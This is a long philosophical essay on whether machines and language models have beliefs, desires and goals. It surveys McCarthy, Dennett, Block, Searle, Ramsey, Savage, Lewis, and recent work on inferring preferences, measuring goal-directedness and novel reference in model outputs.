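McCarthy also attributes beliefs to very simple machines, partly to provoke people who think such talk is sloppy. He allows a thermostat three beliefs, "The room is too cold", "The room is too hot" and "The room is OK", and one goal, that the room should be OK. In his account, the thermostat has no opinion about the weather or who won the battle of Waterloo, and it doesn't understand the concept of being too cold.

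He thinks the beliefs we attribute to a machine should be as consistent as possible, include the obvious consequences of other beliefs, change sensibly as new information comes in, and explain the machine's actions as ways of pursuing its goals. We should also attribute no more beliefs than we need, which is why stones have none. He admits that the benefit is modest for a single thermostat, but thermostats measure temperature in many different ways, and the three beliefs describe what they have in common.

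More complex systems give us better reason to talk this way. McCarthy says that a program for planning trips would have to attribute knowledge to travel agents and to the airlines' reservation computers. The program would need to identify which of them could provide information about a flight, but not how they stored it.

Dennett agrees that the thermostat is a believer of a very limited sort, but he credits it with even less than McCarthy does. The same device could regulate the water in a tank if an engineer connected it to a valve and a float, so little in it makes its states about heat. If the engineer instead gave the thermostat a camera that recognises shivering people, a way of being told that the room is cold, and enough geography to expect cold weather in Winnipeg in December, and it also bought its own fuel and checked the windows for draughts, it could do far fewer other jobs without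 being rebuilt. There would then be much more reason to say that its states are about the temperature of the room. Dennett thinks that human beings are at the far end of the same scale, and that there is no point on it where real belief begins.

Many people find Dennett's view too generous. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a stricter test, using the example of an animal that gets food in many ways, in response to different signals. No single chemical or mechanical explanation covers just those cases, but "it wants food and does what it thinks will get it" does. A simple thermostat would fail this test, since one mechanism explains everything it does. The travel agent might pass, because it can learn of a cancellation from the timetable or from the user, and can respond by rebooking, sending a message or looking for a bus.

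I think the test improves on Dennett's account while keeping most of it. Dennett claims that belief comes in degrees, but this doesn't commit him to saying that the lowest degree is worth calling belief. The harder cases for him are machines that behave as well as a person but seem to have no intelligence at all.

### Block's lookup table

Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), describes such a machine. He defends "psychologism", the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the kind of information processing that produces it. He had a general objection to defining mental states by behaviour, which is that our descriptions of behaviour already involve the mind. In an extract from his work in edX's *24.09x Minds and Machines*, he points out that the same movements might be throwing something or dancing about to get rid of ants. His machine avoids this problem because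 it only exchanges typed messages, as in Turing's test. The argument runs as follows:

1. In an hour, two people can type only a finite number of different conversations.
2. So there could be a list of every conversation of that length in which one side's replies are sensible, whatever the other side types.
3. A machine could store the list. When someone types a message, it finds a stored conversation that begins that way and sends the next line. It then looks for one that begins with everything said so far, and continues until the hour is up.
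4. This machine would reply sensibly to anything anyone typed, including things that nobody ever does type.
5. But it only looks up what its programmers wrote, so the only intelligence involved is theirs.
6. So the ability to reply sensibly to anything isn't enough for intelligence.

The machine is a problem for Dennett because the intentional stance works very well on it. Someone playing chess with it by message could predict its moves by working out what it ought to do, and the pattern in its replies is as real as the pattern in a person's.

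One reply is that the machine is impossible. If each conversation contained only 100 words, from a vocabulary of 1,000, there would be 1,000¹⁰⁰, or 10³⁰⁰, sequences of words. Even if only one in 10¹⁰⁰ made sense, 10²⁰⁰ would remain, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Dennett makes a related point about brains. Adding a few inputs or words to a system can multiply its internal complexity many times over, so anything that copes with the world as flexibly as we do must use a much more economical method than a list.

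This is a good reason to trust behaviour as evidence. A machine we met that passed a long, unrestricted test could not be Block's lookup machine. Block can accept this, since he is asking what intelligence is, not how to detect it. If believing is just being predictable from the intentional stance, an existing lookup machine would have beliefs, and its size is irrelevant.

A defender of Dennett could instead require that the behaviour be produced in the right way, and deny that retrieving complete conversations from a list qualifies. This agrees with most people's judgement about the machine. It also fits the small network that printed 5 for 68 + 57, where it mattered whether the network had a mechanism for adding or a table of answers. But the defender then has to give up the claim that success in prediction is all there is to belief, since two systems could be equally predictable in every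 possible situation and only one of them would have beliefs. The concession need not be large, because ruling out one kind of mechanism doesn't mean requiring sentences in the head. Still, someone who knew nothing about a system's workings could no longer be sure that it had beliefs, however well she predicted its behaviour.

### Original and as-if intentionality

John Searle thinks the intentional stance misses the difference between having a mind and behaving as if one had. In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) imagines a man in a room who knows no Chinese but follows a rulebook for answering Chinese questions with Chinese symbols. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand them. Searle concludes that running a program isn't enough for understanding. He also objects to McCarthy's claim that thermostats can be said to have beliefs, and argues that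 a theory of the mind should start from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats don't.

In later work Searle distinguishes three kinds of claim that sound alike. A thirsty person wants water, and her desire is about water whatever anyone else thinks. Searle calls this *original*, or intrinsic, intentionality. The word "water" on a bottle is also about water, but only because people use it that way, so its intentionality is *derived*. A gardener who says his lawn is thirsty is speaking *as if* it wanted something, and Searle thinks the lawn has no intentionality at all. He would say that the travel agent's messages have derived intentionality, and that its supposed desire to get the user to dinner is like the lawn's thirst.

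Dennett replies in "Evolution, Error, and Intentionality" (1987) that human intentionality is also derived. He first describes a drinks machine that accepts American quarters and is then moved to Panama, where it accepts a local coin of the same size and weight. The local coin puts the machine in the same state a quarter did, so nothing inside the machine settles what the state is about. The state now indicates a Panamanian coin because the new owners use it to detect those coins.

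Dennett then imagines someone who wants to survive in hibernation for several centuries and builds a robot to look after her body. The robot has to find energy, avoid danger and deal with other robots, so she gives it the ability to form its own plans. Searle would have to say that all its intentionality is derived from hers, however clever it becomes. But Dennett argues that our case is the same if, as Richard Dawkins says, people are survival machines for their genes. Our brains respond to things as they do because this helped our ancestors' genes to survive. If our beliefs are genuine despite that origin, the robot's beliefs can be genuine too.

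Searle can reply that natural selection, unlike the robot's maker, has no purposes from which our intentionality could derive. On his view, evolution only produced brains that have it. He seems right about the word "derived", but he still has to say what original intentionality consists in. His answer is that brains have the causal powers to produce it, but he doesn't say which powers these are. Dennett thinks there is nothing to find beyond what a state does and what selection or design has fitted it to do. His argument shows that a system can have a designer and still have real beliefs. It doesn't show that the travel agent has any, and someone who is sure that the man in the room understands nothing will think Dennett has left out what matters.

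### Prediction and answerability

Dennett and Brandom both appeal to standards of reasoning, but for different purposes. Dennett's predictor asks what a system ought to believe so that she can work out what it will do. If her predictions keep failing, she revises her interpretation or returns to the design stance. Brandom's scorekeeper asks what a speaker has committed herself to by what she has said. If the speaker fails to honor a commitment, the scorekeeper can object, but the commitment remains.

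Dennett acknowledged answerability in 1971, when he observed that anyone who asserts something takes on the burden of defending it, since others can ask for evidence that it is true and that the speaker really believes it. But he treated this as a feature of believers that can talk. On his account, a mouse that avoids the hole where the cat is waiting also has beliefs, although no one can ask it for its reasons.

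The two approaches can give different results for the same system. Suppose the travel agent tells the user that it will hold a seat for her until six, but it has always released such seats at half past five. The best prediction is that it will do so again, so Dennett would not attribute to it an intention to wait until six. Someone who accepts the agent as a speaker in Brandom's sense would say that it is committed to holding the seat, however often it has failed to in the past. The user would be wise to confirm by half past five, but she would still have grounds for complaint if the seat was gone at a quarter to six.

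## Whether behaviour settles which beliefs and goals a system has

Dennett's predictor adopts whichever interpretation predicts a system best, but several interpretations may predict it equally well, even for a single choice. Suppose the travel agent is indifferent between 30 euros in cash and a ticket that pays 100 euros if the 19:05 is late and nothing if it isn't. This indifference is compatible with more than one belief about how likely a delay is.

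Let p be its credence, or degree of belief, that the train will be late, and let u(x) be the value it places on x euros, with u(0) = 0. If it values the ticket in proportion to its chance of winning, then

u(30) = p × u(100)

If every extra euro is worth the same to the agent, p is 30/100, or 0.30. But if value is proportional to the square root of the amount, so that each extra euro matters less, p is √30/√100, or about 0.55. The same choice therefore fits an agent that expects the train to be on time and one that thinks it will probably be late. Changing the prize doesn't distinguish the two agents, because if the ticket paid 50 euros, both would be indifferent between it and 15 euros.

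### Ramsey's method and Savage's theorem

The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey found a way to separate credence from value in "Truth and Probability", which he wrote in 1926. Applied to the travel agent, it works like this:

1. Choose an event that the agent doesn't care about for its own sake, such as a coin landing heads.
2. Offer it 100 euros if heads and nothing if tails, or nothing if heads and 100 euros if tails. If it is indifferent, its credence in heads is one half, however it values money.
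3. Find the cash sum that it would accept in place of either bet. That sum is halfway in value between nothing and 100 euros. For the first agent it is 50 euros, and for the square-root agent 25.
4. Repeat this with the new sums to divide the scale of value more finely, then go back to the train ticket.

After five such steps, we would know that the square-root agent values 28.22 euros about 0.53 times as much as 100 euros, and 31.64 euros about 0.56 times as much. Since 30 euros lies between these amounts, the agent's credence in a delay lies between 0.53 and 0.56.

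Ramsey's method assumes a fairly rational agent, whose preferences are consistent from one question to the next and who weighs every prize by its credence in winning it. Suppose another agent values each euro equally but will give up money to avoid any gamble, and so accepts 40 euros in place of the coin bet. Ramsey's method would wrongly imply that this agent cares less about each further euro.

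The American statistician Leonard Savage generalised the approach in 1954. As *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) explains, his theory concerns preferences among acts, where an act assigns an outcome to every possible state of the world. The train ticket is an act. Savage proved that if someone's preferences satisfy certain axioms, there is exactly one set of probabilities, and one scale of value apart from the choice of zero and unit, on which she always prefers the act with the higher expected value. One axiom requires that she can rank any two acts and that her rankings never go in a circle. Another requires that when she ranks two acts, she ignores the states in which they have the same outcome.

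Savage's theorem presupposes preferences among all possible acts, far more than anyone could observe. It also presupposes that the value of an outcome doesn't depend on which state occurs. Suppose money is worth twice as much to the travel agent if the train is late, because it will need a taxi for the user. If it otherwise values each euro equally, its indifference between the cash and the ticket means that 30 + 30p = 200p, so its credence p in a delay is only about 0.18.

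*Revealed Rationality* (2026) proposes testing language models with existing methods that need only a limited number of choices. One checks whether a bettor could profit from the model's probabilities whatever happens. If a model gives a probability of 0.6 both to a train being late and to its being on time, it should be willing to pay 60 euros for a ticket that pays 100 euros if the train is late, and another 60 for one that pays 100 euros if it is on time. It would spend 120 euros and get back 100. But passing such tests shows only that a model's choices fit *some* coherent set of beliefs and values.

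### Many goals for the same behaviour

People often choose badly, and an interpreter who allows for this faces a harder problem. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a machine that tries to learn what a person wants by watching her. The machine has to work out both her goal and how she gets from that goal to her actions, including any mistakes she tends to make.

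Armstrong and Mindermann assume an observer who knows how the environment works and what the person would do in every situation, so further observation would add nothing. They define a goal as a score between −1 and 1 for each action in each situation, and a decision procedure as any rule that takes a goal and returns an action for every situation. They prove that for any behaviour and any goal, some decision procedure returns that behaviour when given that goal. The proof is almost trivial, because the procedure can ignore the goal.

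Here is a small case, with scores for how well each booking serves the user:

| Situation | Score for the 18:10 | Score for the 19:05 | The agent books |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 18:10 is running | 1 | 0.5 | the 18:10 |
| The 18:10 is cancelled | −1 | 0.5 | the 19:05 |

At least four pairs of goal and procedure produce exactly these bookings:

- The agent has the goal in the table and picks the booking with the highest score.
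- It has the opposite goal, with every sign reversed, and picks the booking with the lowest score. It wants to keep the user from her dinner and fails every time.
- It has no goal, since every booking scores 0, and it follows a fixed list of what to book when.
- It gives a score of 1 to whatever it in fact books and 0 to anything else, and picks the highest score.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the last three pairs, which most people would call needlessly complicated, are not so if complexity means the length of the shortest computer program that specifies a pair. Any pair that fits the behaviour also generates it, so no such pair can be much simpler than the behaviour. A program for the fixed list or the self-approving goal needs only a few instructions besides those that generate the behaviour, so both are close to the minimum. Reversing a goal and its procedure adds little more than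 two minus signs. These claims hold for any reasonable programming language, although one could invent a language that made any chosen pair short.

They also conjecture that the pair most people would accept for a real person is much more complex than these, because it has to specify exactly how strong each of her biases is. Even if this is false, the sensible pair would only tie with the others on simplicity.

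Their other example shows how different pairs of beliefs and goals can explain the same action. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house. Only four tens would beat her, and Bob is unlikely to have them, but he has been betting with great confidence. She calls. She may want the money and be relying on the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and take his confidence as a sign that he has the tens. Her behaviour in other games might help to decide between these explanations, but only if the observer also assumes something about how she thinks.

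### What the result shows about norms

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about goals and good reasoning, which she can't derive from what she observes. People often agree about what others want and where they go wrong, so they must share some of these assumptions. Wilder, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, similarly concludes that any behaviour by a language model fits some sufficiently bizarre set of beliefs and preferences, so attributing them is useful only relative to some standard of what a rational agent would believe and do.

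This supports Davidson and Dennett. An interpreter who rejects the idea that the travel agent wants to ruin dinner but always fails is relying both on its bookings and on the assumption that agents are usually competent at getting what they want.

But the theorem doesn't show which assumption is right. An interpreter could assume perfect rationality, rationality with random mistakes, or, as Stich suggested, the same bad habits that people have, and these assumptions would give different goals to the same person. The theorem also doesn't show that the missing assumption must be a norm of reason. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that if we could read Alice's decision procedure, we might see whether she used the odds or Bob's manner. We would still have to know what the symbols in the procedure stood for, but a representationalist can say that causes inside her settle that too. So we need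 something besides outward behaviour and simplicity, and standards of reasoning are one candidate.

The choice of assumption affects how researchers can test language models. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models for the probability that a patient had a certain condition and, in a separate conversation, for a decision about the same patient. They assumed nothing about which outcomes the models valued, except that a decision's value could depend only on the decision and on whether the patient had the condition. If it could also depend on other details of the case, they could have explained any decision by saying that the model preferred that decision for that patient.

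With this restriction, the reported probability should contain everything relevant the model has gathered about the illness. Once we know the probability, also knowing the decision should not help us predict who is ill. Yamin and colleagues found that it did help, so the reports did not fully capture what the models had used, though the discrepancy was small for the strongest models.

### Lewis's constraints

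David Lewis offers a fuller set of standards in "Radical Interpretation" (1974). He asks how all the physical facts about a person, whom he calls Karl, could determine what Karl believes, wants and means. He proposes six principles:

- *Charity*: Karl believes and wants what he ought to, given his evidence and upbringing.
- *Rationalisation*: his beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does.
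- *Truthfulness*: he belongs to a community whose members try to say what is true in their language and expect the same of others.
- *Generativity*: a finite and fairly simple set of rules gives the meanings of his sentences.
- *Manifestation*: his beliefs normally show in what he is disposed to say.
- *The triangle principle*: when he sincerely says something, his words mean what he thereby expresses a belief in.

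The principle of rationalisation rules out a travel agent that wants to ruin dinner and picks the booking with the lowest score. It doesn't rule out one that wants to ruin dinner and believes that booking the 19:05 will do so, since that belief and desire would give it a good reason to make that booking. Charity rules out this second agent because everything in the timetable counts against its belief, so both principles are needed.

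Even together they leave some strange interpretations. The agent might want its users to reach Leeds until the end of 2030 and Hull after that. Everything it has done so far and all of its training fit this goal. In "New Work for a Theory of Universals" (1983), Lewis responds by preferring natural contents, which group together things that really resemble each other. He treats this preference as part of charity, since a reasonable person might want a long life but would not want "a long life unless she was born on a Monday". He would use the same preference to choose plus over quus.

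A preference for natural contents excludes the goal about Hull, but it is less reliable for artificial systems than for people. Some neural networks sort images by features that predict the right label but that people can't see. So the content that seems most natural to a human interpreter may not explain what such a network does.

### Harmless and harmful indeterminacy

Davidson and Dennett accept that more than one interpretation may remain after an interpreter has used all the evidence and every standard, but they don't think this matters. Davidson compares two such interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which assign different numbers to the same temperatures. Savage's theorem leaves the same freedom in the scale used to measure value. In "Real Patterns", Dennett goes further and allows that two interpreters could attribute different beliefs to the same person and sometimes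 make different predictions. If both do equally well overall, he thinks there may be no further fact about which is right.

The comparison with temperature fits the reversed goal well. Anders Celsius's original scale ran from 0 for boiling water to 100 for freezing, but nobody who used it thought boiling water was cold. Similarly, "picks the lowest score on the reversed scale" may just be a roundabout way to say "picks the highest score". The first phrase describes a different agent only if the goal is separate from the procedure, for example a state that would stay the same if someone repaired the procedure to pick the highest score. An agent that really had the reversed goal would start to ruin dinners after that repair.

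In other cases, such as whether Alice wants Bob's money or his affection, the answer matters to Bob and to anyone who wants to help her. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem that if an assistant doesn't know a person's goal, then whatever it does, its shortfall on some possible goal is at least half the largest shortfall possible.

Beliefs can remain open in a way that matters even if the interpreter assumes that the agent is rational. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, describe a medical system that chooses between two treatments and has learned exactly how often each one works. They give two models of how the treatments work, either of which the system might have learned. Both fit every observation, but they differ about what would happen if another drug changed all the patients' blood pressure. Working through their equations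 gives these success rates:

| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary patients, on either model | 40% | 60% |
| Patients on the other drug, first model | 20% | 80% |
| Patients on the other drug, second model | 80% | 40% |

A rational system would give ordinary patients treatment B whichever model it had learned. For patients on the other drug, it would choose B if it had learned the first model and A if it had learned the second, and its past behaviour doesn't show which it would choose. Bellot and colleagues also prove that observers can sometimes rule out some of a system's future choices. So rationality and past behaviour narrow down what a system believes but don't settle it. This uncertainty is a problem for a doctor who has to decide whether to use the system on new patients.

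### Measures of goal-directedness

Some computer scientists have tried to measure how well a goal explains a system's behaviour. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, build on Dennett's intentional stance. They compare the predictions of someone who thinks the system is pursuing the goal, more or less competently, with those of someone who guesses at random. For a single decision with n options, their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), comes to

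MEG = max over β of E[ln q_β(a) − ln(1/n)]

Here a is the system's action, and E is the average over its behaviour. The predicted probability q_β(a) is proportional to e^(βU(a)), where U(a) is how well the action serves the goal. The number β represents how reliably the system pursues the goal, and the formula uses the β that best predicts the system's behaviour. This model of behaviour assumes as little as possible beyond a given level of success.

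In their example, a mouse can move towards some cheese, which is worth 1, or away from it, which is worth −1. If it moves towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction gives that move a probability of 0.8. The average logarithm of the predicted probabilities is then 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or about −0.50. Random guessing gives ln 0.5, or about −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0.

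A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because "it avoids cheese" predicts its behaviour just as well. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could make its score negative. The self-approving goal is a problem here too, since any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the highest possible score for the goal of doing whatever it does. To avoid this, researchers have to choose in advance which features of the world the goal may be about, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese. For the same reason, MacDermott and colleagues say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces would tell us little.

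In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that no such measure can be objective. They point out that if there is no cheese in the maze, wandering at random is as good a way of pursuing cheese as any other. MEG gives every mouse in this maze a score of 0, which seems right if the score represents evidence, because nothing a mouse does there is evidence about whether it is pursuing cheese. Their objection about how finely to describe a goal is stronger. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, or any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and it would take the same path in each case. A researcher could test it in other mazes, but would still have to decide which differences between goals to test for.

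Low scores are also ambiguous, because a system may fail from lack of ability rather than lack of interest. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore compare what a model achieves with what its own abilities would allow:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result with its abilities − random result)

Everitt and colleagues asked models to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, measuring each block as often as they liked with an inaccurate ruler. They estimated the best result a model could achieve by testing skills such as measuring separately. Suppose that random choices give a tower of 15 cm on average, the model's skill at measuring would allow 18 cm, and its tower is 17 cm high. The model scores 2/3 for goal-directedness, because it gained 2 of the 3 cm it could have gained over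 random choices. Most of the models they tested in spring 2025 fell short of full goal-directedness, often because they took too few measurements when measuring was only part of a larger task. The method takes the goal from the instructions, so it measures how much of its ability a model uses for that goal, not whether the model has a different one.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had a language model navigate small mazes to a goal square. It always collected the key when it needed one to open a door. When they removed the door, making the key useless, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. Perhaps the model had some desire for keys that nobody had given it, or perhaps it only wanted to reach the goal square and planned badly when a key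 was nearby. Its moves fit both explanations, and Arghal and colleagues argue that researchers also need to examine what happens inside the model.

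## The interpretationist case for beliefs in language models

Someone who can't tell whether the model in the maze wanted keys or only planned badly may still think that it wanted something. Interpretationists can likewise leave open exactly what a language model believes and argue only that it has some beliefs. Their argument has two premises:

1. If the best explanation of a system's behaviour is that it has beliefs and desires and acts fairly rationally on them, then it has beliefs and desires.
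2. This is the best explanation of much that some language models do.
3. So some language models have beliefs and desires.

The first premise is interpretationism, which representationalists reject. The second is partly empirical, but it also depends on what makes one explanation better than another.

### What makes an explanation good

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, judge an explanation by whether its predictions are accurate, cover many circumstances that we can specify independently, and are easy to work out. "The apple fell because it wanted to reach the ground" is easy to use, but we can't tell when the apple wants this except by watching it fall. If we say that a friend bought coffee because she wanted some, we can predict that she will want less after three cups and probably want more tomorrow. Predictions from atomic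 physics would be more accurate, but nobody could work them out.

People can be wrong about whether an explanation is good. Someone who chatted for an hour with ELIZA, a simple program from 1966, might think that its beliefs explained its replies. Lederman and Mahowald argue that we can predict ELIZA's replies better, including its mistakes, by treating it as a lookup table. An interpretationist can therefore say that ELIZA has no beliefs, even if it seemed to have them.

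Their example for language models is a professor called Lu. If someone tells a model that Lu teaches French history and asks what else is true of Lu, it might reply that Lu does research, holds office hours and reads French. A complete explanation would cite the training text, the training objective and the weights, but nobody could use it to predict the reply. We can predict it by supposing that the model believes Lu is a French history professor and has ordinary beliefs about such people. This works even when the model makes something up. If it says without evidence that Lu teaches at Harvard, we can predict that it will put Lu's office in Cambridge. But if its further answers about Lu were unrelated to each other, the attribution would stop being useful, and if this happened with every subject, an interpretationist would conclude that the model had no beliefs.

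### A name that nobody had used

The psychologist Alison Gopnik compares language models to libraries and printing presses, which pass on what people have written. Lederman and Mahowald call their version of this idea "bibliotechnism" and add the claim that models have no beliefs, desires or intentions. On this view, a model's text can have meaning only in the way a photocopy does. If a page blows into a faulty photocopier and the machine copies it by accident, the word "Shakespeare" on the copy still refers to the poet, because the copy derives from something a person wrote.

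Models also write sentences that no one has written before, but Lederman and Mahowald think a bibliotechnist can explain this. They imagine a program that replaces the names in a sentence with others chosen at random. Given "Shakespeare was born in 1564", it might print "Plato was born in 1564", which is false but meaningful, because the words come from human text and the program reliably preserves the sentence's structure. A program that chose every word at random might also print a perfect sentence, but only by luck, and the sentence would be as meaningless as one formed by wind in sand. Language models are more like the first program. They write intelligible text because they learned from it, and they would write gibberish if they had been trained on gibberish.

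New names are harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical person, make up an unrelated name for them and give true facts about them without revealing who they were. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who grew paranoid, joined the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. Lederman and Mahowald take the name to refer to Robespierre. If nobody had used it for him before, it can't have inherited this reference from the training text. In their other example, a model draws a picture out of keyboard characters, names its parts and describes the picture using those names. They don't report a trial of this task, though they cite experiments that make success likely. The parts didn't exist until the model drew them, so no one could already have named them.

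According to a standard theory that goes back to Kripke, a speaker introduces a name by intending to use it for a particular thing. If GPT-4 intended "Marion Starlight" to refer to Robespierre, there is no puzzle. A bibliotechnist has to find the source of the reference in people instead, and Lederman and Mahowald consider four possibilities:

- *The raters who helped to train the model.* Their feedback steers it towards what people want. But a model without such feedback could probably do the task well enough too.
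- *The model's makers.* A thermometer can report a temperature that nobody has ever thought about, because its maker meant its numbers to stand for temperatures. But suppose two teams build the same model, one to estimate how probable sentences are and the other to chat. It would be odd if only the second team's model produced meaningful text.
- *The user.* She may intend the new name to refer to whoever fits the description. But if a random process happened to produce the same request, the reply would seem to refer just as well.
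- *The reader.* Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever suggest that what an interpreter could come to know from a text helps to give it meaning. But imagine a frog that evolved to croak something like "rain" only on nights before rainy days. People could learn about the next day's weather from it, although it would not be speaking English.

Lederman and Mahowald find the last possibility the most promising. Their objections to all four rely on judgements about cases that not everyone will share. In Kripke's example of the adding machine, the same melted wire is a fault if the designer wanted plus and a success if he wanted quus. Anyone who accepts this may not find it odd that two identical models differ in what their outputs mean. Samuel Wheeler, who appeals to the intentions behind a model's design in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, could give this reply. The problem is worse for Steffen Koch,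 whose view Wheeler opposes, because Koch holds that names in a model's output refer through chains of communication that lead back to the people who wrote the training text, and no such chain connects "Marion Starlight" with Robespierre.

The example is also ambiguous, because most of the description fits Louis Antoine de Saint-Just, who sat on the same committee and was guillotined on the same day. If the model had intended to refer to Robespierre, that would settle which man the name stood for, but an interpretationist needs evidence of that intention in the answers the model would give next. These should include, for instance, that Starlight had been a lawyer in Arras. If the answers fitted Robespierre in one run and Saint-Just in another, we would have little reason to think the model had intended to refer to either.

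Lederman and Mahowald claim only that novel reference is some evidence that models have beliefs and intentions. They have some sympathy for a bibliotechnist who accepts that most of a model's text is meaningful but denies that the model's new names refer to anything. This position avoids the problem, but it requires saying that some apparently meaningful text isn't meaningful.

### Whether models act on what they represent

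Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, are more cautious. They think there is strong evidence that language models have inner states that represent the world. But beliefs and desires also involve dispositions to act. They quote Robert Stalnaker, who says to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if the belief were true. A system could therefore represent a great deal and still behave too haphazardly to have beliefs.

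Some interpretationists don't think it matters that many models can act only by producing text, since a person who could only type would still have beliefs. Some of their evidence that models have beliefs comes from experiments with the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and both get nothing if the other refuses. One version of ChatGPT offered more if it had already played the responder. A later version didn't, but it demanded less as responder if it had already made a proposal. This might show that the models took account of the other player's position, or only that the earlier rounds, which were still in the prompt, influenced the later text.

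Agents that write software provide better evidence. They divide a task into parts, write and test code, and try something else when a test fails. It is natural to say that such an agent believes the code has a fault, wants to give the user what she asked for and has a plan for doing so. Goldstein and Levinstein have three doubts about this description:

- The agent's goals come from the user's instructions.
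- It starts each session without any memory of the last.
- Its behaviour depends on its original training, its later training, the developer's instructions and the user's, and these may not add up to a coherent set of desires.

The first two doubts are fairly weak. A human travel agent also gets her goals from her customers and still intends to book what they ask for, and someone who forgot everything overnight could have beliefs during the day. The third is more serious because it bears directly on the second premise of the interpretationist argument. If a small change in the wording of a request changes what a system pursues, no single set of desires explains its behaviour well. Perhaps each conversation involves a different agent, or perhaps the system has one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and doesn't always say what it believes. Goldstein and Levinstein mention both possibilities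 and leave the question open. They suggest testing how a model's strategy in a game changes when researchers vary the prompt.

Goldstein and Levinstein also discuss Grace Helton's argument that a person has a belief only if she can change it in response to strong evidence against it. A model's weights normally stay the same after training, which may seem to rule out beliefs, but they reply that models do respond to new evidence within a conversation. On Helton's view, then, a model might have beliefs about what it has just read but none about what it learned in training.

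### "It only predicts the next word"

A common objection to the second premise is that we don't need beliefs to explain what a language model does, since we already know that it predicts the next word. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, point out that the objector must show both that the two explanations compete, so that accepting one means rejecting the other, and that the one without beliefs is better.

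A description of a system's mechanism does not obviously compete with a description in terms of beliefs. A complete account of the neurons in the coffee drinker's brain would not show that she didn't want coffee. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (Shevlin 2026) supports this point with the cognitive scientist David Marr's distinction between three levels at which we can describe an information-processing system. For temperature sensing, we can say what the system is for (detecting when it is too hot or too cold), what procedure it uses (comparing signals from warm and cold sensors), and which nerves and brain areas carry this out. Each description leaves room for the others. Similarly, an engineer can describe a model's matrix multiplications, or say that it computes probabilities for the next word, without ruling out a description in terms of beliefs.

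The training objective doesn't rule out beliefs either. Predicting the next word of "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is also a logic task. A model may have learned to reason in order to predict the word, or it may have found a shortcut. We can't tell which just from knowing that it was trained to predict.

The explanation "it predicts the next word" assumes less, but it fits any output, so it isn't clearly better either. If the model had said that Lu sells fish for a living, the objector could have explained that in the same way. She can make her explanation more informative by adding that the model only matches superficial patterns. Her explanation then predicts that small changes to a question will make the model fail, but this testable prediction comes from what she added.

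Models sometimes fail in this way. In an old riddle, a father dies in a car crash, and the surgeon about to operate on his injured son says "that boy is my son". The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Some models still gave this answer when the riddle said that the mother had died in the crash. Grzankowski and colleagues argue that isolated failures like this don't show that a model can't reason, because people make similar mistakes. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people answer "two" without noticing that it was Noah's Ark. This is a fair point, but an interpretationist still has to consider how common the failures are, since enough of them would make pattern matching the better explanation.

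The objection is stronger when the evidence for a mental state is the model's own report. People often write that they are happy, so a model trained on their text will probably write this too, whatever state it is in. Shevlin thinks reports of feelings are especially doubtful because some mental concepts are "deep", meaning that they depend on how a system works as well as on what it does. For example, people who say they have no mental imagery can often tell whether two drawings show the same object from different angles, which most people do by picturing the object turning. We say they do this without imagery, not with another kind of imagery. Shevlin considers belief "shallower" because we usually attribute it based on how someone tends to behave, but representationalists deny this. Training also gives a model many examples of people explaining what they did, so the travel agent's "because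 the 18:10 is cancelled" is weaker evidence of a belief than the way it books trains.

A more useful rival explanation is that the model writes what a person would be likely to write. This is as easy to use as the belief explanation and gives the same predictions about Lu. But to work out what a person would write, we usually ask what that person believes, so this explanation still relies on beliefs, but attributes them to an imagined writer. Shevlin raises a related difficulty for the idea that models merely play roles, since role play normally requires someone with beliefs and intentions. He refers readers to an unpublished manuscript by Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman on this point.

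### Do meaningful outputs need intentions?

Like Lederman and Mahowald, Hattiangadi and Schoubye connect meaning with intentions, but the two pairs argue in opposite directions. Lederman and Mahowald observe that "Marion Starlight" appears to refer to someone, and take this as evidence that the model has intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye start from the claim that models can't plausibly have the right kinds of intentions, and conclude that the models' outputs have no literal meaning.

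So the dispute depends on which starting point is more secure. Interpretationists will say that nobody can know that a model lacks intentions without first checking whether intentions would explain what it does. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can answer that text may appear meaningful when it isn't, as when the wind happens to form words in sand. They can also explain how such text might be useful. A user could learn from the agent's message that her train isn't running, just as people learn from smoke that something is burning even though smoke has no intentions.

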